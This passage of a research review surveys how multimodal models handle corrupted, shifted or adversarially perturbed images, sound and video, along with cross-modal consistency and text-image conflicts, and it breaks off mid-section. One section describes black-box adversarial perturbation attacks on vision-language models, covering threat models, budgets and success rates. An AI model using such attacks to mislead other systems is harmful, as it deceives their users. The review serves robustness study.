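All these corruptions are synthetic, and it is unclear how well they represent real damage. Qiu and colleagues checked this for motion blur, using 4,913 sharp images and counterparts with real blur. They compared sets of images using FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of their image features. The synthetically blurred images had an FID of 15.9 from the images with real blur, compared with 22.9 for the sharp images. Qiu and colleagues call the synthetic blur a faithful approximation, which seems generous, since adding it reduced the distance by less than a third and they tested only one kind of damage. *R-Bench* (2024) instead simulates damage along the whole route by which a real image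 reaches a model. It also found models that answered correctly about the original image but invented details about the damaged one.

### Mild damage can be worse than severe damage

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that how bad an image looks to a person is often a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 kinds of change to the images, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. They used 869 questions sampled from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

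On MMBench, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. The mildest setting of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points, and stronger settings reduced them less. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from upsampling, which resizes the image, and elastic distortion, which bends it locally. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these changes disrupt the small patches into which encoders cut an image, while darkening leaves the pattern within each patch intact. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. *Res-Bench*, a separate benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, tests changes of resolution, with 14,400 samples at 12 resolutions.

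This seems to conflict with MLLM-IC, where geometric changes were the least harmful group and lowered performance by about one point. Part of the difference comes from how the papers define "geometric". Qiu and colleagues use the term for changes that transform the whole image in one way, and put local bending in a separate group, which lowered performance by nearly six points. Saxena and colleagues count elastic distortion as geometric.

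Some of the measured losses may not be model errors. Flipping the images top to bottom lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and flipping them left to right lowered scores by 6.9. But if the question is whether the tram is to the left of the bakery, a left-to-right flip changes the correct answer, while the benchmark keeps the old one.

To judge the size of a loss, it helps to know how much the image contributed in the first place. Saxena and colleagues divide the accuracy lost by the improvement over the blind baseline:

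relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy without images) × 100%

On MMBench, the strongest upsampling removed 65.6% of the benefit of having the image; at 100%, the damaged image would be no more useful than no image. On MMMU-Pro, images added only 11.9 points on average, so a seemingly small drop in score can remove most of the benefit.

Relative error becomes unstable when images add little to accuracy. Qwen3-VL-4B had an average relative error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which means corruption improved its accuracy. Images added 7.1 points to its accuracy, so the improvement was about half a point, or two or three of 532 questions. A slightly unlucky run on the clean images could produce this difference.

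### Undamaged objects in unusual places

Models can also struggle with a sharp photograph because of where the object is. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the position, size, orientation and surroundings of objects in a benchmark of 428,000 images. They tested 21 models on two simple tasks: naming an object from 90 categories and identifying which of eight directions an arrow points in.

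As the position varied, GPT-4o did best, but on average it named only 31.5% of the objects and got 78.2% of the arrows right. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 5.9% and 40.2%. Guessing would give about 1% and 12.5%. The models were bad at the tasks, but these averages don't measure how much accuracy they lost because the position varied, since there is no standard position to use as a baseline.

Llama 3.2 11B read 27.2% of arrows correctly in the middle of the image and 35.9% around the edges, where one might expect it to do worse. LLaVA-1.6 was equally inaccurate on objects in both places. A LLaVA model's accuracy also fell steadily as objects shrank to about a hundredth of the image's area, then levelled off near its minimum. An object of that size is a tenth as wide as the image, so it would be less than two visual tokens across in Gemma 3, which divides a photograph into 16 by 16 tokens.

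Fan and colleagues also replaced letters in ordinary text with wrong characters and blurred the result. The models tended to write the words the context suggested rather than the characters on the page. A model can therefore replace damaged input with what the context predicts, much as it does when an image is missing, and the reader has no sign that this has happened.

### Accuracy lost and self-consistency

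Researchers score these tests in two main ways. Accuracy lost is a model's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on damaged ones. Self-consistency is the similarity between the model's outputs for the clean and damaged versions of an input. Researchers can measure self-consistency without reference answers, so they can apply it to thousands of captions and transcripts.

The two can disagree because accuracy lost is a net figure:

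accuracy lost = share of answers that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about images, and blurring the images turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Its accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of its answers have changed. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, therefore separate destructive effects from corrective ones. They report that mild corruption can slightly raise accuracy even while the model's underlying predictions deteriorate.

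In the opposite case, a model is stable and nearly always wrong. Fan and colleagues measure consistency as one minus the standard deviation of performance across the variations:

C = 1 − √[ (1/N) Σᵥ (Mᵥ − M̄)² ]

Here Mᵥ is the performance on variation v, M̄ is the average, and N is the number of variations. A model that fails every time has a standard deviation of zero and gets a perfect score. The overall robustness score combines this measure with the similarity of the outputs and a rating by a language model, but a model that consistently fails can still score high. When object positions varied, the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6 named 1.7% of the objects and scored 96.8 for robustness, while GPT-4o was right about 18 times as often and scored 98.3. Small differences in these scores also deserve little weight. The published results give Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D identical robustness scores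 in seven of eight columns, although their accuracies are very different, which looks like a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in MMCBench, where a model that always writes poor captions can get a high consistency score, so they also compare captions with the original image. This comes closer to measuring correctness, but it depends on CLIP similarity scores, which can miss the one detail that matters. A caption that changes tram 5 to tram 6 stays very similar to the original, while a correct caption in quite different words may look less consistent.

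Neither method handles a model that declines to answer well. MiniGPT-v2 came last in MMCBench's captioning test, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images. Declining may be the best response if the damage has destroyed the evidence, but it is a failure if the tram is still plainly visible, and similarity scores don't distinguish between these cases.

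Most models err in the other direction, answering when they should decline. *MoHoBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that the picture can't answer. Its corruption experiment tested five Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on images damaged in three ways. Reduced contrast made some models decline more often and others slightly less often. Even when the damage was severe, the models tended to answer.

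### Damaged sound and video

MMCBench also includes speech recognition. Zhang and colleagues applied 16 kinds of damage to recordings, including background noises, compression, speed changes and missing stretches, and compared the transcript of each damaged recording with the transcript of the clean one. For Whisper Large, a widely used speech recogniser, the average similarity was about 0.96 for randomly chosen recordings with light damage and 0.76 for difficult recordings with heavy damage.

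These results only partly carry over to a model that answers questions about sound. Most of the 41 systems were dedicated speech recognisers, and the test did not require them to identify a tram bell or use what a speaker had said. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their similarity measure responds more to overall meaning than to small changes in characters or words. A wrong platform number could make the transcript of a station announcement useless but barely change the score.

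Some damage to a video is not visible in any single frame. *MVTamperBench*, by Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, tests five kinds of tampering: rotating, masking, substituting, repeating and dropping parts of a video. Dropping three seconds can leave every remaining frame sharp, but if a tram stopped during those seconds, the video no longer contains the answer to "Did the tram stop?", and a model's answer should express uncertainty. A benchmark therefore has to check, for each question, whether the tampering has removed the evidence.

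Research on deliberate attacks also focuses mostly on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues 65 works in detail. Of these, 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio, and only four specifically target video. The paper covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so the latest studies of sound and video may be missing.

### What the adversary knows and may change

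An adversarial result means little without its threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and may change. Jain and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. The adversary has full access to the model in a white-box setting, partial access in a gray-box setting, and no access to its inner workings in a black-box setting. Of the 65 works they cover, 36 assume a black box, 16 assume a white box, and the rest assume a gray box or a mixture. Users of a commercial model would normally face black-box attacks, because developers keep the parameters secret.

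The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ. Researchers usually write the limit as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. With p = 0, the limit applies to the number of values that change, so an adversary could change a few values drastically. A common budget is 16/255 with p = ∞. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by up to 16 steps, about 6% of the range. The budget is meant to keep the change invisible, but a change of 16 steps may well show up as a faint texture on a clear sky.

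Researchers also have to define a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, while a targeted one must produce a particular answer, such as "a bus". Jain and colleagues define an untargeted attack in terms of correctness, by how far the output moves from the true answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define it in terms of stability, requiring only that the output differs from the one for the original input. Taken literally, their definition would count a reworded caption, or a wrong answer that becomes right, as a successful attack. They note that the field has no consensus on what adversarial robustness means.

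The surveys divide the field in different ways. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by goal. Of the 65 works, 20 cover attacks meant to make answers wrong, 21 cover attacks on safety rules, 14 cover attempts to take control of the model's behaviour, and 11 cover tampering with training, with one work counted twice. Only the first group is directly about the accuracy of answers.

Jiang and colleagues sort attacks by modality and list the datasets used. Most are ordinary benchmarks, such as MS-COCO for captions, VQA-v2 for questions about images, and ActivityNet for video. The attack results therefore inherit the weaknesses of those benchmarks, including questions that a model can answer without using the image.

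*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of failure. One damaged input can mislead everything that comes after it, a perturbation can break the match between modalities, or inputs that are harmless separately can do harm together. The second is the most relevant to the largest set of measurements here.

### Breaking the match between image and text

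A perturbation can move the tram photograph's internal representation away from that of any text that describes it correctly. The connector then passes the language model the usual number of visual tokens, but their content is wrong and may now be more suggestive of a market stall. The language model may reason sensibly from these tokens and still give a wrong answer.

*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., USENIX Security 2026) measured the effect of such an attack. The black-box threat model is fairly demanding. The adversary has a public image-and-text encoder but knows nothing about the target's parameters or design and never sends it a trial image. The attack is untargeted, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

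They altered 1,000 MS-COCO images and tested seven open and three commercial models on captioning and on 5,162 questions. GPT-4o rated how closely each caption matched the meaning of human-written ones, and these ratings are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Question accuracy, original | Question accuracy, altered | Caption score, original | Caption score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
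| BLIP-2 (OPT 6.7B) | 57.9% | 40.4% | 77.3 | 56.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 48.0% | 31.3% | 63.7 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.5% | 60.2% | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 76.1% | 52.4% | 73.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0% | 52.4% | 80.5 | 26.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 80.2% | 54.9% | 79.6 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.5% | 54.2% | 79.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 62.2% | 84.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.4% | 61.4% | 81.3 | 44.0 |
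| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 57.9% | 85.0 | 39.1 |

The study reports that the open models lost 58.37% on captions and 31.63% on questions, relative to their original scores. Their average accuracy on questions fell by about 23 percentage points, from 72.0% to 49.4%. The commercial models lost between 11 and 22 points, which is somewhat less than most of the open models but still a large drop for an adversary to cause without access to the models. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbation may transfer less well to the commercial models because their designs differ more from the public encoder, but the models' developers publish too little to confirm this.

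Captions probably suffered more than answers because a model needs the image to write a caption but can often infer part of an answer from the question. The main comparisons include three earlier attacks, all of which reduced question accuracy less, but no blind baseline, so some of the remaining 49% could come from questions that a model can answer without the image. They also lack a test with random noise of the same size, which would directly measure how much of the loss comes from choosing the perturbation deliberately.

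Guessing may also explain most of the apparent robustness of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the open models, the attack lowered accuracy on these questions from 82.7% to 68.7%, and accuracy on questions with open answers, other than numbers, from 67.1% to 37.6%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that yes-or-no questions are more robust, perhaps because it is hard to reverse the meaning of a prominent object. But guessing alone gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions. The attack removed 14 of the 32.7 points above that level, or 43%. It removed 44% of the accuracy on open answers, where guessing gives almost nothing.

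### Attack success rates and model size

Attack studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the adversary's goal, which also depends on what researchers count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong about 48% of the time on the altered images, but it had already been wrong 19% of the time on the originals. If an attack succeeds only when it turns a right answer wrong, the rate is at least 35% (28.7 ÷ 81.0), assuming each answer is scored as either right or wrong. For captions, researchers must also choose a score below which a caption counts as a failure. With a threshold of 50, the attack succeeded on an average of 55.3% of images, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. More than 95% of captions for the original images scored above that threshold, so few of these failures existed before the attack.

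A small loss under attack doesn't make a model better overall. Two LLaVA variants with encoders trained to resist perturbation lost only one and three points on questions, but they scored 13 to 16 points below LLaVA-OneVision on the unaltered images. They still scored higher than it on the altered images.

A larger language model helped very little. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL have encoders of the same size, and their caption scores under attack were similar. In the InternVL3 family, robustness rose sharply between the 14-billion and 38-billion versions, where the encoder grows from about 0.3 billion to 6 billion parameters. The language model also grew, so this comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but together the two families suggest that the encoder matters more.

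The evidence on whether larger models handle ordinary variation better is mixed. Fan and colleagues found that larger models of the same design gave more stable results, while Saxena and colleagues found that the rate of severe failures did not follow parameter count. Neither result isolates the effect of the encoder. A larger language model may produce better guesses about what a blurred photograph shows, but it can't recover a route number that the encoder has already lost.

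## The same content given as text, image or sound

An input can change form while staying complete and undamaged. A user might type the question "What vehicle is outside the bakery?", say it aloud, or photograph it written on a note. A model has cross-modal consistency if it gives the same answer each time, whether or not that answer is correct.

A model can be equally accurate in every form and still be inconsistent, because it may get different questions right in each. It can also be inconsistent even when it reads the content correctly. For example, it may transcribe a photographed note perfectly but answer a question about it less accurately than if the note had been typed.

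### Typed questions and pictures of questions

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a benchmark that presents each question as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. In a multiple-choice mixture, for example, the question is an image and the options are text. All three prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. To separate reading from answering, a fourth prompt asks the model only to transcribe the image, and the main results include only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly.

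Misreading probably explains little of the inconsistency. When van Sprang and colleagues excluded transcription errors, no model's consistency changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. A model could still transcribe a question correctly and misread it when solving it, but they made this less likely by using large black type on white and leaving out long questions.

Most of the questions come from the public benchmarks MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The models' training data may have included the text of these questions, which would favour the typed form. The researchers therefore wrote 150 new problems in which three to five letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. A model might receive several equations such as 2A + B = 15 and have to calculate 3B − A + 2C.

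### Three measures

The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of all N questions that get the same answer in every form, right or wrong:

RER = |{q : f(q, text) = f(q, image) = f(q, mixed)}| ÷ N

Here f(q, m) is the model's answer to question q in form m. The other two measures use correctness. Let C(q, m) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N꜀ be the number of questions the model gets right in at least one form. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) is the share of those questions that it gets wrong in another form:

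CFR = |{q : 1 ≤ Σₘ C(q, m) < 3}| ÷ N꜀

Max modal coverage (MMC) is the share of all questions that the model gets right in at least one form:

MMC = |{q : Σₘ C(q, m) ≥ 1}| ÷ N

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each given as text, image and sound. It gets 70 right in all three forms, 15 right in only one or two, and 15 wrong in all three. For five of those last 15, it gives the same wrong answer each time.

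- RER = (70 + 5) ÷ 100 = 75%
- CFR = 15 ÷ (70 + 15) = 17.6%
- MMC = (70 + 15) ÷ 100 = 85%

The five repeated errors raise the RER but don't affect the other measures. Such errors can make up much of a weak model's RER. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had an RER of 20.3% on GSM-Symbolic, but its MMC and CFR imply that it solved only about 0.2% of the questions in all three forms, so nearly all of its agreement came from repeated wrong answers.

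MMC has the opposite problem, because it gives the model three chances. The same model had an MMC of 68.7%, but much of that is probably due to lucky guesses, since it scored between 25% and 30% on MMLU in each form, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Results for 15 models

Average RER across the four sets of questions ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The table shows accuracy on the new equation problems for eight of the 15 models.

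| Model | RER | CFR | Equations as text | Equations as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 42.7% | 49.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
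| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The lowest score mostly reflects weak ability. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny copied an example from the prompt instead of transcribing the equations, so it got zero for consistency on that set. The highest scores come from small commercial models that ran with little or no extended reasoning, and larger or newer models might do better. But size alone made little difference. InternVL3 scored 78.4% with 14 billion parameters and 80.8% with 78 billion, and the 72-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL scored a point below the 32-billion one.

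Text usually worked best. On MMLU, 12 of the 15 models were more accurate with text than with images, by 1.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 28.6 points for Phi-3.5. On the equations, only nine models did better with text, and several of the differences were just one or two problems. The equations are therefore weak evidence for Van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion that models inherently perform better with text. Familiarity with the typed questions could explain part of text's advantage on the older benchmarks.

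Memorisation can't explain the inconsistency itself. GPT-4o-mini solved between 61% and 65% of the new equations in each form and transcribed every image perfectly, but for only 39.3% of the equations did it give the same answer in all three forms.

REST has no condition that repeats the typed question in slightly different words. A model that often makes mistakes in long calculations may change its answer after any small change to the prompt, so some of the measured inconsistency may have nothing to do with images.

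### Resolution, colour and font

A harder version, REST+, shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images, using three fonts at three resolutions plus one coloured version. The typed version and all ten images must now get the same answer, so scores would fall even if nothing else changed. The best RER was 72.1%, and the ranking of the models changed.

Low resolution makes text harder to read. Going from 200 to 50 dots per inch reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency from 76.3% to 53.6% and its rate of perfect transcription from 94.3% to 57.4%. Among the questions it transcribed correctly, its consistency was slightly higher at the lower resolution. Van Sprang and colleagues report that higher resolution improves consistency even when the model reads the text correctly. That holds for nine of the 15 models, including GPT-5-mini, whose consistency rose from 75.1% at the low resolution to 84.0%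 at the high one, but Gemma 3 12B's fell from 73.0% to 65.7%.

All 15 models were more accurate with at least one text colour than with black, and 13 were more accurate with red. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so the published comparison is between about 180 questions per colour and the whole sample in black. The best of six small samples will often beat the average by chance, and the questions printed in red may have been easier.

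Font had no clear effect on accuracy in REST+. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the font could change accuracy by up to 38 points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. Sun, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while REST+ measured consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues also reported accuracy by font in REST+. A more likely explanation is that the two studies used different fonts and prompts, and that REST+ counted only correctly transcribed questions.

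### Transcribing before answering

In REST, having models write out the words in an image before answering had mixed results. This step could help a model that reads the words correctly but answers worse from an image than from text. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the equations by 10.1 points and Phi-4's on ARC by 9.0, but it lowered the small DeepSeek-VL2 model's accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 points and InternVL3-2B's on the equations from 33.3% to 9.3%.

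Sun and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the model transcribes the image and then receives the transcript as a new typed question. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text, 30.7% with an image and 94.8% with the two-step method. But GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5% with the image alone to 68.2% with the two-step method. Transcribing first can help some models on some tasks, but it doesn't help reliably.

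They attribute the original loss to some models reasoning less when the question is an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's average reply on the arithmetic problems shrank from 617 characters to 32, which leaves little room for working. The effect isn't universal, since five of the seven models did about as well or slightly better with images on these problems. Reduced reasoning also can't explain all of REST's results, because those prompts explicitly asked for step-by-step reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still fell from 79.4% to 50.5% on GSM-Symbolic.

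Sun and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "modality gap", a term also used for the separation between modalities in a representation space. The two gaps may be related, because van Sprang and colleagues found that models with more similar representations of matching words and images tended to be more consistent.

### Six arrangements of text, image and sound

REST does not include sound, but *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. Each of its 10,220 multiple-choice items has a context in one modality, such as a picture of a barking dog, and four options in another, such as four recordings. Each item appears in six arrangements of modalities, for a total of 61,320 questions. They cover recognition, space, time, language and general knowledge. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

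| Context | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or video | Text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text | Image or video | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Sound | Text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text | Sound | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Image or video | Sound | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Sound | Image or video | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |

Sound is the weakest modality for both models. Wang and colleagues measure this by replacing one modality with another while holding the third fixed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, replacing text with sound gives

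(60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7

which they report as a disparity of −49. Since this is a sum of two differences, the average loss is about 24 points. Replacing pictures with sound costs about 16 points on average, and replacing text with pictures costs about 8. People lose about 5 points when sound replaces text, so the models' difficulty is mostly their own.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also does 8.8 points better with a picture as context and text as options than with text as context and pictures as options, and Qwen2.5-Omni does nearly 17 points better. The paper's results table is clear on this, although one sentence in the text reverses the direction. Picture options require the model to interpret four images instead of one, which may be harder in itself. People also did 3.8 points worse with picture options.

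Giving models the same content in two forms at once didn't reliably help. When the context was given as both picture and sound and the answer options as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.2 points higher than with pictures alone, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.4 points lower.

Wang and colleagues also report how much each model's accuracy varies across the six arrangements. PandaGPT's accuracy varied by far the least among the omni-modal models, but only because it scored about 25% in all six.

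### Spoken and written questions

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four open-weight models the same academic and reasoning questions in writing and in speech. All four were less accurate with speech on both benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 70.2% on the academic questions and from 72.7% to 59.9% on the reasoning questions.

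One of the four reasoning tasks caused most of that second loss. In "web of lies", people make statements about whether others are telling the truth, and the model has to follow the chain of statements. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 89.6% on it with text and 52.0% with speech, about the level of guessing, but did no worse with speech on a navigation task. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern. Without web of lies, the Qwen model in that study scored 1.9 points higher with speech than with text. The average loss from using speech therefore depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes.

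Comparing average accuracy understates how often results differ between text and speech. Of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were written and 107 correctly only when they were spoken. Its accuracy was 12.6 points higher on the written questions, but 34% of the questions were answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other.

*VākQA* (2026) tested a Gemini model on factual questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Speaking a question instead of typing it made the answer worse in 21.2% of cases and better in 13.1%. Typing the question in English instead of Telugu made the answer worse in 18.8% of cases and better in 16.5%. The two changes affected about the same share of answers, though the switch to speech did more harm overall. Much of what looks like cross-modal inconsistency may be a general sensitivity to how a question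 is presented.

Transcribing first is no more reliable for speech than for images. When Hsu and colleagues transcribed the recordings with a separate speech recogniser and gave the language model the transcript, accuracy rose by 7.5 points on the reasoning questions but fell by 11 points on the academic ones. The layout of the questions and options also changed, which may partly explain both results.

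Some comparisons of speech and text don't test consistency. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compares commercial voice systems with separate text systems, and acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of modality. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) compares a speech model with the text model from which it was built. A loss in performance can come from forgetting, where speech training damages what the model knew, or from cross-modal inconsistency, where the model gives different outputs for matching speech and text.

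A model can also give a different kind of reply when a question is spoken instead of typed. In the disaster study by Gupta and colleagues, AudioFlamingo answered a typed question about a dust advisory with advice to stay indoors, close the windows and wear a mask outside. When a person spoke the same question, the model replied that "the elderly individual should follow safety protocols". It apparently treated the recording as something to describe, not as a user's question. The study used 40 prompts and one speaker, and scored the similarity of the replies without checking whether the advice was correct.

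### When a new form changes the content

Someone waiting in the rain might mutter, "Lovely, another full tram." A transcript is enough to identify the vehicle, but it gives much less evidence of whether the speaker was pleased. If a model answers "annoyed" from the recording and "pleased" from the transcript, the RER counts an inconsistency, although each answer may be reasonable given its input.

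Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to define this. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer. The extra information in the audio is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

If ΔI is close to zero, the two forms have the same content for that question, and a model should answer both the same way. If ΔI is large, a model that always answers both the same way is not using the tone of voice. Whether a recording and its transcript have the same content therefore depends on the question.

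Current models make uneven use of the information that speech adds to text. On a test that included questions about stress, intonation and emotion, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text, although answer formatting contributed to the difference. Billa compared speech models with a system that transcribes the recording and then answers from the text alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat this text-based system at detecting sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%, but matched it at recognising emotions. Three open-weight models did clearly worse than the text-based system on emotions.

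People also word questions differently when they speak than when they write. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested casual spoken wording on a text-only model. This wording made the prompts 23% longer and reduced accuracy, and deleting fillers such as "um" did not restore it. Tests that use written questions read aloud word for word don't measure this loss of accuracy.

Converting an image of a page to plain text can also lose information carried by the layout. In a tram timetable, for example, the columns show which stop each time belongs to, but a plain list of the words and numbers does not. This loss may help explain why GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% on questions about scientific papers when Sun and colleagues supplied the text, but 77.3% when they supplied images of the pages. They attribute the higher score to training on many real documents. They had removed questions that depended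 on tables and figures, but the images still showed headings and spacing, which may have helped.

It is harder to make text and an image carry the same content when the image shows objects rather than words. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, and GPT-5-mini scored 96.4% with a text description, 94.0% with a diagram and 61.5% with a photograph. A diagram gives the full position, as a list of pieces does, but in a photograph one piece may partly hide another.

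*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures, so that a drawing of a tram might stand for "tram". All 42 models tested scored lower, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Pictures of the printed words caused a much smaller loss, which suggests that the models mainly struggle to recognise what a picture stands for. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others.

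Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a word and a picture are never perfectly equivalent, because a picture shows one instance of what the word names in general. To check the substitutions, they asked two people to pick each picture's intended meaning from several choices, and the two were right 92% and 89% of the time. But a question contains 4.6 pictures on average. If people recognise each picture 90% of the time, independently, they would recognise all of them in about 62% of questions (0.9^4.6). Some of the models' errors may therefore come from meaning lost when pictures replaced words. Measuring how many would require people to answer the complete questions in both forms.

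## When text and image disagree

Suppose the tram photograph is sharp and complete, but its caption reads "A bus stops outside the bakery". The two inputs can't both be right, even though neither is missing or damaged. Research on such conflicts covers three situations, which differ in whether a right answer exists.

The first is a false-premise question, which conflicts with the image. For example, a user asks "What colour is the bus?" about a photograph that shows only a tram. The right answer is that the photograph contains no bus. This is a borderline case of modality conflict, because the question presupposes a bus but doesn't support any particular colour.

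A contradiction between a supplied text and a supplied image is a modality conflict in the full sense, and the task often determines which source to follow. If a photograph shows a tram outside a bakery but the caption calls it a bus, the model should answer "tram" when asked what the photograph shows and "bus" when asked what the caption says. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, give the example of a diagnosis in which the scan should outweigh the patient's notes. But if the user only asks which vehicle stopped outside the bakery, and nothing indicates which source is reliable, neither answer is right on its own. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) treats pointing out the contradiction as the ideal response in such cases.

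Supplied evidence can also conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. For example, a document might say that a tram line opened in 1931 when the model learned 1913. If a user asks what the document says, the model should answer 1931, but if the user asks when the line opened, it should give the true date, which could be either. How often a model follows the document therefore doesn't measure its accuracy.

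### Questions with false premises

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* introduced MMMC, a dataset of false-premise questions. The photographs and original questions came from Visual Genome, an annotated image collection. GPT-4o-mini replaced an object, attribute or relationship in each question with one that the photograph doesn't show. It also wrote a reference answer from text alone, with the false detail identified. People then checked the questions and answers. The dataset has 20,000 items, with 2,000 set aside for testing.

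The hallucination rate is the percentage of responses that wrongly accept the false detail. Two language models judged the responses separately.

| Model | Hallucination rate, judged by Llama 3.3 70B | Hallucination rate, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.3% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.1% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4% | 48.0% |
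| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.6% | 40.6% |

Every rate is above 40%, although the judges differ by more than 11 points on InstructBLIP. The models caught false objects most easily and had the most trouble with false relationships. The smallest model hallucinated least, but both judges rated the overall quality of its responses slightly lower than that of Qwen2-VL-7B's.

Like mirage rates, these rates need to be reported alongside accuracy on ordinary questions, because a model that objected to everything would score perfectly. The models tested are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

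A model may accept a false premise in a question because it has learned that people usually ask about things that are there, not because it favors text over images. Testing for a preference between modalities requires two sources that each support a different answer.

### The case for text preference

The best-known evidence comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models have "blind faith in text". The researchers used 5,500 questions from four tasks, covering photographs (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematics with figures (MathVista) and the brands behind web pages. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote one description supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. Wikipedia passages served as irrelevant text. For the web pages, the text was the page's HTML, which the researchers altered to suggest the wrong brand. The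 prompt warned the models that the text could contain errors.

Deng and colleagues ran each model with the image alone, the text alone, and both. They kept the questions on which the first two answers differed, and calculated

text preference ratio = answers matching the text ÷ (answers matching the text + answers matching the image) × 100%

If a model gives the text's answer to 45 of 100 such questions, the image's answer to 30, and some other answer to 25, its ratio is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. These are the ratios when the text was wrong:

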